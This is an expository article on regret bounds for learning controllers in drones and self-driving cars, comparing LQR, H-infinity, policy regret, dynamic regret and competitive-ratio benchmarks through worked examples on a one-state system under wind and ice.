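# Regret bounds for learning controllers in drones and self-driving vehicles outdoors

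## Control under unknown conditions and the meaning of regret

A controller is the program that turns a vehicle's measurements into commands, many times a second. Outdoors, it has to work under conditions its designers could not list in advance. A drone hovering beside a building meets irregular gusts from around the corner. A car following a bend on dry asphalt reaches a shaded, icy stretch, where the steering angle that kept it in its lane no longer does.

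Learning controllers adjust their own parameters as they operate. For some of these, mathematicians can prove a *regret bound*, which is an upper limit on how much more loss the controller accumulates over a whole trip than the best policy from a chosen set would have. That policy is chosen after the trip, using the recorded wind and ice conditions.

### The model and the loss

The theory describes a vehicle at step t by a list of numbers, its *state* x(t). For the drone these might be its distance from the point it should hold and its velocity, for the car its offset from the lane centre and its heading error. The *control input* u(t) is the command, such as thrust or steering. The *disturbance* w(t) is whatever part of the next state the model failed to predict. The basic model ties them together linearly:

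x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, and B describes how the command changes it. For a drone that moves along a line, with ten time steps a second, A adds a tenth of the velocity to the position, and B adds a tenth of the commanded acceleration to the velocity. The term w(t) represents a gust as a change in velocity that the controller did not command.

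A system with one state variable is enough to show most of what matters. In x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), x is the drone's drift from its target position, u is the command, and w is the wind. With no command and no wind, the drift shrinks by a tenth per step.

The same equation can describe ice, but it fits less well because the size of the disturbance then depends on the command, whereas a gust is the same whatever the drone does. Let x be the car's offset from its intended line, and suppose the ice halves the effect of steering. From x(t) = 1, a command of −0.54 should leave the car 0.36 off its line. It ends up 0.63 off, so the disturbance is 0.27. A command of −0.9 would have produced a disturbance of 0.45.

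A *policy* is a rule that turns the observations so far into the next control input. A *feedback* policy uses the measured state, and the simplest kind multiplies it by a fixed number, u(t) = −k x(t), where k is the gain. The *loss* is the penalty for each step. For the small system it will be x(t)² + u(t)², which penalizes both drift and control effort. Much of the theory allows any convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), including one that changes from step to step.

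In *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026), the controller chooses u(t) before it has either the loss function or the disturbance for that step. It then measures the next state and calculates the disturbance as w(t) = x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t). This calculation is correct only if A and B are right and the sensors capture the whole state.

### Two older ways of treating the disturbance

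The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) assumes that the loss is quadratic and that w(t) is random noise, drawn independently with mean zero, usually from a Gaussian distribution. The best controller can then be found exactly by working backwards from the last step. The expected future loss is a quadratic function of the state, so the best input is a multiple of the state. For the small system, the expected future loss settles at p x² plus a constant, where p = 1 + 0.81p/(1 + p). This gives p ≈ 1.48 and a gain of 0.9p/(1 + p) ≈ 0.54. If the noise has variance 1, the lowest average loss per step that any policy can achieve is also 1.48.

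A steady wind from one side violates the assumption. Suppose w(t) = 1 at every step, which has the same mean square as before but a different mean. With gain 0.54, the drone settles 1.56 from its target point and incurs a loss of 3.15 per step, more than twice the design figure. A constant push of −0.99 against the wind would reduce the loss to 0.99 per step, but a rule that only multiplies the current state cannot produce that push.

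Worst-case control, best known in the form of H-infinity control, assumes no probability distribution and is designed for the most harmful disturbance within an assumed bound. In the standard linear version, the designer minimizes the largest possible ratio of total loss to total squared disturbance. For the small system, this gives a gain of 0.9, which cancels the old state completely, so that x(t+1) = w(t) and the loss is 1.81 times the squared disturbance for any wind pattern. With a gain of 0.54, the worst ratio is 3.15, which occurs in the steady wind.

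This protection increases the loss in ordinary weather. In random noise, a gain of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.81 per step instead of 1.48, or 22% more, for the whole flight. If the design assumes a maximum gust, a stronger one voids the guarantee. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) add in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* that the worst-case problem may be computationally hard to solve when the loss is not quadratic.

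In *Online & Non-stochastic control*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Hazan and Singh use a drone flying through unknown wind and rain as their motivating example. They call random-noise control overly optimistic for such a flight and H-infinity control overly pessimistic. The small system supports both descriptions. Designing for random noise when the wind isn't random doubles the loss, while designing for the worst case when the wind is random adds about a fifth. An engineer choosing between only these two gains and expecting steady wind could reasonably pick 0.9, but neither design changes after take-off.

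### Policy regret

A controller that began with 0.54 and moved to 0.9 once the wind proved steady might get some of the benefits of both. Such a controller is hard to judge because its total loss depends heavily on the weather it meets. Regret deals with this by comparing policies under the same weather.

Fix a *benchmark class* Π, a set of policies. Record the disturbances and loss functions of the actual run. For each policy π in Π, work out the states and inputs it would have produced from the same start under those same disturbances, which Xu calls the policy's counterfactual trajectory. Writing c_t for the loss function at step t, and x^π and u^π for the states and inputs under π, the *policy regret* after T steps is

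Regret(T) = Σ c_t(x(t), u(t)) − min over π in Π of Σ c_t(x^π(t), u^π(t)),

with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

Let Π contain only two policies, the gains 0.54 and 0.9. The drone starts at x(1) = 1, and the wind pushes it by 1 at every step. The learning controller uses a crude rule. It starts with 0.54 and switches permanently to 0.9 after recording a disturbance of 1 or more.

| Policy | State at steps 1, 2, 3 | Loss at steps 1, 2, 3 | Total loss |
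|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.54 throughout | 1, 1.36, 1.49 | 1.29, 2.39, 2.87 | 6.55 |
| Gain 0.9 throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 1.81, 1.81, 1.81 | 5.43 |
| Learning controller | 1, 1.36, 1 | 1.29, 3.35, 1.81 | 6.45 |

The policy regret is 6.45 − 5.43 = 1.02. In still air, the fixed gains give totals of 1.48 and 1.81, while the learning controller keeps its gain at 0.54 throughout and has zero regret. The best policy in hindsight depends on the weather, so nobody can identify it before the flight.

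Each benchmark policy follows its own trajectory, and this matters a lot for the comparison. The learning controller's mild first command left the drone at 1.36 in step 2. Evaluating the two gains at the states the learning controller visited would give a total cost of 4.97 for gain 0.54 and 6.97 for gain 0.9. Gain 0.54 would then look much better, although its total cost is 6.55 when the drone uses it from the start.

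Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected to using the standard definition of regret for games in which past actions affect later losses. An algorithm can score well by steering into a position where every alternative is equally bad. Such an algorithm, they wrote, "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". They defined policy regret instead, with fixed sequences of actions as the competitors. In control, the competitors are usually feedback rules, which respond to the states their own actions produce.

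Arora and colleagues also proved that policy regret cannot always be kept low. In their counterexample, if the player's first action is a particular one, the opponent sets every later loss to 1, whatever the player does afterwards. Low policy regret is possible if each loss depends on only a limited number of recent rounds. A vehicle's state also carries the effects of past actions and gusts, and stabilising feedback makes those effects fade. With gain 0.54, the effect of a gust on the small system shrinks to 36% of its previous size at each step and is below 1% of the original after five. This is why theorems about regret in control usually assume a stabilising feedback law.

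A regret of 1.02 after three steps means little unless we know how it grows. If the wind stays steady, the learning controller now behaves exactly like one with a fixed gain of 0.9, so its regret stays at 1.02, which averages 0.34 per step after three steps and about 0.01 after a hundred. A controller that kept a gain of 0.54 would soon add 1.34 to its regret at every step, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average excess loss per step tends to zero. Many bounds grow like the square root of T. For example, a bound of 5√T allows a regret of 50 after 100 steps (0.5 per step) and 500 after 10,000 steps (0.05 per step).

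A theorem has to guarantee this for every sequence of disturbances allowed by its assumptions, and the crude rule doesn't achieve it for all of them. If a single gust were followed by an hour of ordinary turbulence, the rule would stay stuck at 0.9, where the loss is 1.81 per step, compared with 1.48 at 0.54.

A controller can also have low regret and still have high loss. In steady wind, the better of the two gains loses 1.81 per step, while a constant push would lose 0.99. A controller could therefore have no regret against this class and still lose nearly twice as much as necessary. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026), which studies a one-number system with a very uncertain parameter, goes further and argues that regret, by its structure, cannot certify the worst-case guarantee the paper aims for.

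The definition holds the recorded disturbances fixed, but on the icy road the car would have recorded different ones under a different gain, 0.45 instead of 0.27 in the earlier example. The counterfactual trajectory is therefore only an approximation on ice, whereas for gusts it is what the drone would have done, to the extent that the rest of the model is right.

### What "learned" covers

People call a controller "learned" if engineers trained its policy in simulation and froze it before the first flight, or if it keeps changing its parameters in operation, using the disturbances it records. A vehicle can combine the two.

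Regret bounds apply to controllers that learn while operating. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains that statistical learning separates training from testing, while online learning interleaves them. Regret measures how a learning algorithm performs on one particular sequence of data, which need not be random. One can still compute the regret of a frozen policy after a flight, but the theory doesn't guarantee that its average regret will shrink as the flight goes on. The gain of 0.54 in a steady wind is an example of how it can fail to shrink.

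If a vehicle learns both before and during operation, the regret bound covers only the learning during operation. Xu considers a controller that learns from N ready-made policies, which may be nonlinear and may themselves have been trained. For a known linear system, the regret grows no faster than √(T log N) if the distance between the policies' trajectories and the cost of moving between them are both bounded. The bound still holds if all N policies were trained in a simulator with the wrong kind of wind, but it then guarantees only performance close to that of the best of these poorly suited policies.

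### From repeated games to control

The idea of regret came from statistics and game theory. Orabona traces it to Leonard Savage, who in a 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald proposed measuring an action by how far it falls short of the best action for the circumstances. Savage disliked the name, which seems to have come from John Milnor, and thought it "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and found a randomised strategy whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

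Orabona introduces the modern theory with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, measured against the best single guess in hindsight. Over 1,000 rounds that is about 32, or 0.03 per round. The bound holds however the opponent picks, even if future numbers don't resemble past ones, because the best single guess in hindsight can move only a little from one round to the next.

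Online convex optimisation generalises the game to any convex loss. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes a paper by Martin Zinkevich as the field's first seminal paper. Zinkevich's method, gradient descent, shifts the parameters slightly after each round in the direction that would have lowered the loss just incurred. Its regret grows like √T.

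In control, unlike in such games, a bad guess makes the next round harder because the state carries the error forward. Early regret bounds for control mostly assumed random noise, as in LQR. In 2018 Alon Cohen and colleagues allowed the quadratic losses to change over time and obtained regret of order √T, but still assumed random disturbances. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues allowed disturbances to follow any pattern within a size limit and losses to be any convex functions that do not grow too steeply. The regret against the best linear feedback policy still grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

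The field that followed is called online nonstochastic control. Hazan and Singh (2022) posted the first draft of their textbook, *Introduction to Online Control*, in November 2022 and revised it until October 2025, and Cambridge University Press published the finished book in January 2026 (Hazan and Singh, 2026). Hazan, Simchowitz and Singh (2025) taught the subject to control engineers in a December 2025 conference tutorial, *Introduction to Nonstochastic Online Control*. Much of the early theory compares controllers with linear policies. Xu (July 2026) instead asks which linear systems and classes of policies allow sublinear regret at all. The answer depends on how far apart the benchmark policies' trajectories are and on the cost of steering the vehicle from one to another.

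## Choosing the policy to compare against

A regret bound compares the controller with the policy that would have done best in the weather the controller faced. That policy can change with the weather, and no single policy has to be best in all weather. The bound is often summarised as saying that the controller does almost as well as the best policy in hindsight, under any conditions, which can be misread as implying that such a policy exists.

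### A different best policy for every flight

Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control*, define the worst-case regret of a controller C as

max over w of [ J(C, w) − min over π in Π of J(π, w) ].

Here w is the whole sequence of disturbances on a flight and J is the total loss. The minimum sits inside the brackets, so every flight has its own best policy, and a regret bound limits the gap on each of them. Moving the minimum outside gives a different quantity,

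max over w of J(C, w) − min over π in Π of [ max over w of J(π, w) ],

which compares the controller's worst flight with the worst flight of a single all-weather policy.

An engineer who must choose between the previous section's gains of 0.54 and 0.9 before take-off, and who fears a steady wind, picks 0.9 and accepts a loss of 1.81 per step in random wind too. A learning controller with sublinear regret against the two gains must approach a loss of 1.81 per step in steady wind and 1.48, the loss of the 0.54 gain, in random wind. This is a stronger requirement than matching the engineer's choice, because on any given flight the better gain in hindsight loses no more than the one chosen before take-off.

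### Replaying the same wind

To find J(π, w) after a flight, an analyst replays the recorded disturbances using π as the controller. On the icy road, the replay was only an approximation because the disturbance depended on the command. The replay also fails when the disturbance depends on where the vehicle went.

Suppose the drone hovers in the shelter of a building. The wind is 0.1 at the target point and grows by 0.1 for each unit the drone drifts out of the shelter. With a gain of 0.9, the small system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) settles at a drift of 0.11, and the logged disturbance is a steady 0.11. Replaying that log with a gain of 0.1 puts the drone at 0.56, but the real drone would have drifted to 1, where the wind is 0.2. With no command, the replayed drone settles at 1.11, whereas the real one would have kept drifting by 0.1 per step.

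In this case the replay makes weak policies look better than they are, but it can also make good ones look worse. If the learning controller lets the drone drift to 1, the log contains a wind of 0.2, and the analyst calculates a squared drift of 0.04 for the gain of 0.9, when the true figure would have been 0.012.

If the disturbances depend on the vehicle's actions, the regret bound for a deterministic algorithm usually still holds, because it covers every disturbance sequence within the size limit, however the sequence arose. But the benchmark's total loss is then no longer what the vehicle would have lost under the other policy, since that policy could have led to different disturbances.

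Traffic raises the same problem. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) defines regret for several agents that share one linear system. Each agent's benchmark changes only that agent's policy and keeps the other agents' actual inputs. If a car cuts in and the driver behind brakes, a benchmark with a gentler merge still includes that braking, even though the driver might not have braked.

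Arora and colleagues offer a partial remedy for opponents who react only to recent actions. The player holds each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, then learns from the block's average loss, so the losses in most of each block depend only on the current action. This slows learning, so an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3).

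A disturbance that depends on the state and the command can also prevent a controller from identifying the vehicle's true dynamics. Renganathan, Iannelli and Rantzer (2023), in *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control*, study a controller that holds a finite list of candidate models and acts on the one with the smallest squared prediction error so far. They construct a disturbance equal to the difference between a wrong model's prediction and the right one's. The wrong model then fits perfectly, and the controller never settles on the right one. The icy road is an example of this. Halved steering is equivalent to a disturbance of −0.5u(t) on a dry road, so no log of states and commands can distinguish the two. Renganathan and colleagues add that this disturbance need not be the worst one the vehicle could meet.

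### Linear feedback and weighted disturbances

The standard benchmark in this field is fixed linear feedback, u(t) = −Kx(t), where K is a matrix of gains. Agarwal and colleagues allow only *strongly stable* gains, meaning that A − BK can be written as S L S⁻¹, where the norm of L is at most 1 − γ and the norms of K, S and S⁻¹ are at most κ. After n steps, the effect of a gust is then at most κ²(1 − γ)ⁿ times its original size. For the small system with γ = 0.1 and κ = 2, every gain from 0 to 1.8 is strongly stable.

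One good reason to compare against linear feedback rules is that, as Goel and colleagues note, the best controller for random noise and the H-infinity controller are both of this kind. If the class contains both, sublinear regret means that the learning controller's average loss will eventually be no worse than either's. *Adaptive Gradient Online Control* (2021) uses a wider class, linear controllers with their own internal state. Such a controller can add up past errors, as the integral term of an ordinary autopilot does, and so remove the offset that a steady wind causes.

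A *disturbance-action policy* responds to recent disturbances as well as to the state:

u(t) = −K₀x(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

Policies in the class share a fixed gain K₀, which stabilises the vehicle, and differ only in the weights M₁ to M_H. They can imitate linear feedback because the state is a weighted sum of past disturbances. If the small system starts from zero with a gain of 0.54, its state is x(t) = w(t−1) + 0.36w(t−2) + 0.13w(t−3) + …, so the feedback command is −0.54w(t−1) − 0.19w(t−2) − 0.07w(t−3) − …. A disturbance-action policy with K₀ = 0 and these weights issues the same commands, apart from the terms beyond lag H. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general version, with H growing like (log T)/γ.

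Researchers switched from linear feedback to disturbance-action policies because the latter are easier to optimize. Under linear feedback, the state contains powers of A − BK, and the total loss can have several local minima as K varies. Under a disturbance-action policy, the state is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in them and an algorithm can learn them by gradient descent. However, the controller relies on correct calculations of past disturbances.

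The class can be made much larger with only a small increase in regret. Agarwal and colleagues require the weights to shrink at a known rate with age. Xu drops that requirement and limits only the overall strength of the response to disturbances. The regret is then of order √(T log T). A matching lower bound shows that the extra factor of √(log T) is unavoidable, even for a system whose state is a single number and that can recover from any deviation in one step.

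### A fixed input or a steady state

Linear feedback is a weak benchmark when the loss is lowest somewhere other than at x = 0. Hebbar and Langbort (2025) argue this in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, using a system without disturbances. A stabilizing rule u = −Kx brings the vehicle to the origin and keeps it there, because the command at the origin is zero.

Suppose roadworks shift the best driving position one unit to the left of the planned path, so the loss is (x − 1)². With no disturbance, every stabilising gain takes the small system to 0, where the loss is 1 per step. A constant input of 0.1 holds it at 1, where the loss is 0. A controller could therefore have zero regret against all these gains and still drive in the wrong place for the whole trip. Disturbance-action policies are no better here, because they multiply their weights by past disturbances,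 which are all zero. An engineer who knew about the roadworks would measure x from the new line, but in this theory the controller receives the loss only after it has acted.

Hebbar and Langbort compare the controller with the best constant input in hindsight. Without disturbances, this regret differs by at most a constant from the regret against an ideal vehicle that sits at the best steady state from the first step. Their algorithm moves a target state by gradient descent and issues the input that would hold the vehicle there. Its regret grows like √T, with constants that depend on how quickly the system settles.

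They also ran 20 simulations of 1,000 steps on a system with three state variables, random disturbances and a randomly moving target, and the best fixed input consistently had a lower total loss than the best disturbance-action policy. The set-up favours that result, though. Even without control, the simulated system shrinks any disturbance to a third or less at each step, so feedback can add little. The losses are also lowest away from the origin, which is when a constant input is most useful. The result may not hold for a drone that drifts for many steps after a gust.

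*Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, a follow-up by Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), widens the benchmark to every steady state that some affine controller, u = −Kx + v, can hold. The expected regret is still of order √T, but the set of such states is not convex, and each update requires approximately solving a non-convex problem. In simulations, the algorithm did this by searching 100 gains. It updated rarely enough to use less total computing time than the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and it had a lower total loss.

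The wider class has more steady states only because the limit applies to v, not to the whole command. If −Kz + v holds the vehicle at z, a constant input equal to that command also has z as its equilibrium. In the small system with v at most 0.1, constant inputs can reach a steady state of 1. A gain of −0.05 with v = 0.1 reaches 2, but the command there is 0.2. Feedback does help with plants that are unstable on their own, because a constant input would not keep the vehicle near the equilibrium.

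The benchmark also has no advantage in handling gusts, because Hebbar and colleagues use a gain chosen in advance to respond to wind. Their algorithm makes random choices, so they assume that the vehicle's actions don't affect the loss functions. Those functions include the effect of wind, so the drone in the lee of the building would violate the assumption.

### The same vehicle in three winds

The table gives the average loss per step of the best policy in each class for the small system, to show how much the choice of class matters. The loss is x², with no penalty on control effort, and the system runs long enough that the start has a negligible effect on the average. The disturbance policy has one lag and no extra feedback, u(t) = M w(t−1).

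| Wind | Best fixed input | Best gain from 0 to 0.9 | Best one-lag disturbance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Alternating between 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.2, reversing once halfway | about 4 | 0.04 | near 0 |

In steady wind, a fixed input of −0.2 cancels the push. A gain produces no command until the drone drifts, and even a gain of 0.9 leaves it 0.2 off target. When the wind alternates at every step, the gusts mostly cancel out, and the best gain and the best fixed input are both zero. A weight of +1 on the last disturbance does better because each gust is the opposite of the one before.

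Because of the single reversal, any fixed input that suits the first half of the flight is wrong for the second. The best compromise is a fixed input of zero, which leaves the drone 2 units off target, first on one side and then on the other. The one-lag policy with M = −1 makes a single mistake. The drone jumps to −0.4, and the error then shrinks by a tenth of its current size per step, which adds 0.84 to the flight's total loss.

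The ranking depends on the wind, so choosing a class means assuming something about the conditions the vehicle will meet. Someone who reports regret against fixed inputs assumes that the wind has a lasting direction. If the wind reverses, a controller can lose 4 per step and still have no regret. The one-lag policy does well in all three winds because each gust predicts the next, except for one step at the reversal. In independent random gusts of the same size, it does no better than feedback. Both lose 0.04 per step, and the best fixed input loses 0.21.

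The benchmark also depends on where the boundary of the class is set. If the class of gains extended to 1.8, as the constants in the earlier example allow, the best gain in steady wind would have a loss of 0.011 instead of 0.04. A regret bound that does not state κ and γ therefore leaves its benchmark partly undefined.

### Policies that may change during the trip

All the benchmarks so far keep one rule from start to finish. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, object that no single feedback rule suits a flight on which random turbulence alternates with something harsher. If a flight is half steady wind and half random gusts, each with a mean square of 1, and the loss again includes control effort, the best single gain is 0.9, which loses 1.81 per step. Switching between 0.9 and 0.54 at the right moment would lose about 1.65 per step, but policy regret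 against fixed gains doesn't measure that difference.

*Dynamic regret* compares the controller with a benchmark that may change at every step. Some versions restrict the benchmark, for example to one linear gain per step or to the best steady state for each loss function. The bounds usually grow with the total amount the benchmark moves, so they are informative when conditions change slowly or rarely. *Adaptive regret* compares the controller with a fixed policy on every stretch of the flight separately.

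Goel and Hassibi use the strongest benchmark, the *clairvoyant controller*, which knows every future disturbance and can choose any inputs. In their view, designers then don't have to guess in advance which form of policy suits the task, and the benchmark doesn't push the controller being designed towards a single fixed rule.

For a quadratic loss there is an exact formula for the clairvoyant input. In the small system, with loss x² + u², it comes to

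u(t) = −0.54x(t) − 0.60w(t) − 0.22w(t+1) − 0.08w(t+2) − ….

The comparison policy uses the ordinary feedback gain for random noise and adds a correction based on future wind. The weight on the wind shrinks to 36% of its previous value with each step ahead, so wind more than about five steps ahead hardly matters. A sensor that measured the approaching wind that far ahead would provide most of the benefit of knowing the future.

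The next table shows the size of the advantage when the wind has a mean square of 1. The gain of 0.77 is explained below.

| Wind | Clairvoyant controller | Gain 0.54 | Gain 0.77 | Gain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.99 | 3.15 | 2.10 | 1.81 |
| Random | 0.46 | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Alternating | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.81 |

In random wind, no controller without foresight can average less than 1.48, while the clairvoyant controller averages 0.46. Dynamic regret therefore grows by at least 1.02 per step on average throughout the flight. Learning can't lower this minimum, because the gusts are independent and past ones don't help predict later ones. Hebbar and Langbort call it unfair to compare against an unattainable controller of this kind, which is a reasonable objection when gusts are random.

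Goel and Hassibi deal with this growth by measuring regret relative to the wind's energy, Σ w(t)². Their controller minimises the largest possible ratio of dynamic regret to energy. They find this controller exactly by converting the problem into an H-infinity problem for a system with twice as many state variables. An engineer can compute it before take-off if the model and quadratic loss are known, so it is not a learning controller in the sense used so far. In their simulations, it performed at a level between the random-noise design and the H-infinity design.

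The small system behaves the same way. Over all wind patterns, the largest gap to the clairvoyant controller per unit of energy is 2.16 for the gain of 0.54 and 1.59 for the gain of 0.9. A gain of 0.77 is about the best fixed gain by this measure, with a largest gap of 1.27.

### Ratios instead of differences

The *competitive ratio* is the controller's loss divided by the clairvoyant controller's, in the worst case over all disturbances. Goel and colleagues describe the trade-off between this ratio and policy regret. Sublinear regret makes the average loss equal to the benchmark's in the long run, but the benchmark is one policy from a limited class. A competitive ratio uses the strongest possible benchmark but only bounds the controller's loss by a multiple of the benchmark's. The ratio may be infinite. In the three-wind example, the loss did not include control effort, so a clairvoyant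 controller could cancel every gust and have zero loss, making the ratio infinite for any controller with a positive loss.

When the loss includes effort, an engineer would choose a gain of 0.9 to minimize the worst total loss, but 0.54 to minimize the worst ratio to the clairvoyant controller's loss. With a gain of 0.54, that ratio is about 3.2 in all three winds of the last table, and a short calculation shows that it is the same for every wind pattern. With a gain of 0.9, the ratio is 1.8 in steady wind but more than 8 in alternating wind.

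Goel and colleagues prove that a long enough disturbance-action policy can come arbitrarily close to the controller with the best competitive ratio. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues competes with all such policies, so its loss is at most the best ratio times the clairvoyant controller's loss, plus a term that grows more slowly than T. It also keeps its sublinear regret against linear feedback. The result requires a fixed quadratic loss that penalises every input, and some stability conditions, but it is a strong argument for using disturbance-action policies as the benchmark. Ordinary linear feedback can't in general approximate the best competitive controller.

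### What H-infinity control loses

An H-infinity controller prepares for the most harmful disturbance of a given total energy. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, ask what this costs when the actual disturbance is a different one. They call the difference between the two the disturbance-reality gap, Δw, and prove that the dynamic regret is at most

k₁‖Δw‖ + k₂‖Δw‖²,

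where the constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the system. If the worst case really happens, the regret is zero, because even with full knowledge of that disturbance nobody could have done better. The proof covers only starting states for which the worst-case disturbance uses up its whole energy budget, so it does not cover a drone that starts exactly on target.

Karapetyan and colleagues compare the H-infinity controller with one that acts as if a forecast of the disturbance were correct. The forecasting controller's regret is bounded by a multiple of the squared forecast error alone. When the forecast error and the disturbance-reality gap are the same size, the forecasting controller has the lower regret bound. Part of the difference comes from the H-infinity feedback gain, which does not minimize the loss even when the disturbance is known. In 100-step simulations of both controllers on a system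 with a single state variable, the highest regret they found grew as the bounds predict.

The comparison is between upper bounds, so it doesn't show which of the two errors will be larger on a real flight. A simple forecast will probably be closer to the truth than the worst case in calm weather, but the worst case could be closer in a storm that nobody forecast. In the small system, the H-infinity gain of 0.9 gives a loss per step that exceeds the clairvoyant controller's by 0.82 in steady wind, 1.35 in random wind and 1.59 in alternating wind.

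### An opponent who knows the unknown quantity

A pilot whose aircraft has just been damaged would only need to know how the aircraft now flies, not every future gust. *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly* (Fefferman, Guillén Pegueroles and colleagues, 2020) uses such pilots as motivation. It compares the controller with an opponent who knows the one number the controller doesn't know and acts optimally, but who also faces random noise.

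In their model a particle's position q drifts at the rate a + u under additional random noise, where a is an unknown constant. One can read it as a drone in a steady wind of unknown strength, with turbulence on top. The loss is the integral of q² + u² over a fixed time T. If a is known, the best command is

u = −tanh(T − t) q − [1 − sech(T − t)] a,

which pushes back towards the target and against the wind, and fades out as the end approaches. If a is unknown, the controller puts an estimate in its place. The estimate is the displacement that its own commands do not explain, divided by t + 1/σ². The constant σ is the spread of an assumed normal distribution for a. A small σ makes the controller cautious at first about attributing movement to wind.

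Fefferman and colleagues then choose σ so that the ratio of the controller's expected loss to the opponent's is the same for every a. The controller's expected loss is then never more than 17% above the opponent's, however strong the wind and however long or short the flight. The difference between the two losses is less useful here because its worst case is infinite without an initial period of pure observation. They also propose a "fuel tax", which gives control effort more weight in the opponent's loss. The regret is the smallest weight at which the controller does at least as well as the opponent. In the hardest case, with T near 2, that weight is about 1.3 times the normal one.

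The constant ratio also proves that no other strategy can guarantee a lower one. The strategy has the lowest expected loss for the assumed distribution of a, so any other strategy must do at least as badly for some value of a, and its worst ratio is at least as high. The same argument applies to the small system. The gain of 0.54 is optimal for random noise, and its ratio to the clairvoyant controller is about 3.2 in every wind, so no controller without foresight can guarantee a lower ratio over a long flight.

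The problem becomes much harder if the unknown number determines whether the vehicle is stable. Suppose the drift rate is aq + u, where a large positive a makes any error grow quickly. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Bounded Multiplicative Regret*, found a strategy whose loss stays within a fixed multiple of the opponent's for every real a.

In *Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics in a Bounded Parameter Range*, Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2023) characterised the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret when the unknown parameter a lies within known limits. The strategy acts as if a could take only finitely many values, with certain probabilities, and its regret is highest at exactly those values. The proof assumes that a particular differential equation has well-behaved solutions, which they had computed numerically but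 not proved to exist. Their companion paper, *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret* (2023), drops the limits on a and gives a strategy whose regret is within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible.

Renganathan and colleagues compare against a similar policy, but with worst-case disturbances instead of random noise. It is an H-infinity controller that knows which model on the list is true. They measure regret by the squared distance between the states and inputs of the vehicles run by the two controllers, since two controllers can perform equally well while steering in opposite directions. Their adaptive controller has sublinear regret by this measure, even though a suitable disturbance can stop it from ever identifying the model. They use regret to find where a controller could improve, and do not recommend it as a measure of robustness.

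An informed opponent is a natural benchmark for a damaged or overloaded vehicle, but the exact results cover only one state variable and one unknown, and they exclude vehicles whose response to commands is unknown. Carruth and colleagues consider a particle that moves either with the command or against it, with equal probability. They conjecture that no best strategy exists, because at some moments the controller would gain by issuing an unlimited command for an instant to see which way the particle moves.

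## Writing wind, terrain and weather into the model and the loss

Every benchmark in the previous section needs a model to replay the trip and a loss to score it. An engineer therefore has to decide where each outdoor condition belongs before anyone can compute regret. There are four places for it: the disturbance, the matrices of the model, the sensor readings and the loss c_t. The first three appear in a slightly extended version of the basic model,

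x(t+1) = A(t) x(t) + B(t) u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t),

where y(t) stands for the sensor readings and e(t) for their error.

### Four entry points

The disturbance term w(t) includes gusts and slopes. A 5% uphill slope reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.5 m/s² whatever the driver does, which makes it a clear example of a disturbance. w(t) usually also includes the swinging of a payload under a drone, although the drone's own manoeuvres help cause it.

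Ice changes B(t), because the same steering angle or brake pressure produces less force. It also changes A(t), because tyres damp sideways motion less on ice. Worn propellers change B(t) too. If a 1.5 kg drone's propellers lose a tenth of their thrust, the shortfall is 1.5 N in a hover and 2.2 N in a climb that needs 50% more thrust.

The loss changes when the target moves or when the car should avoid part of the road surface. Loose gravel along the right edge of a lane could add a convex penalty of max(0, x − 0.3)², where x is the car's position in metres to the right of the centre. A pothole in the middle of the lane is harder to handle because the car can pass it on either side but shouldn't drive over it. The loss then has two separate minima, so it is not convex. The section on obstacles covers this problem.

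Fog, glare and poor satellite positioning affect the sensor readings y(t). *Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control* (Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, 2020) allows both w(t) and e(t) to follow any bounded pattern, and its controller never sees the state. The controller subtracts the modelled effect of its past commands from the readings to estimate what the sensors would have shown if it had done nothing. It then bases its commands on that estimate. With a known model, its regret still grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. However, C stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a satellite outage that removes the position reading altogether. If a drone then navigates by velocity alone, a bias of 5 cm/s puts its position estimate off by 3 m after a minute.

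The next table shows the small system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) under one condition at a time. The drone starts at x = 1 with a gain of 0.54. The last column gives the disturbance the controller would calculate from its readings.

| Condition | Entry point | Command | True next state | Calculated disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gust of 0.2 | w(t) | −0.54 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
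| Command has half its usual effect | B(t) | −0.54 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Target moves to 0.5 | c_t | −0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
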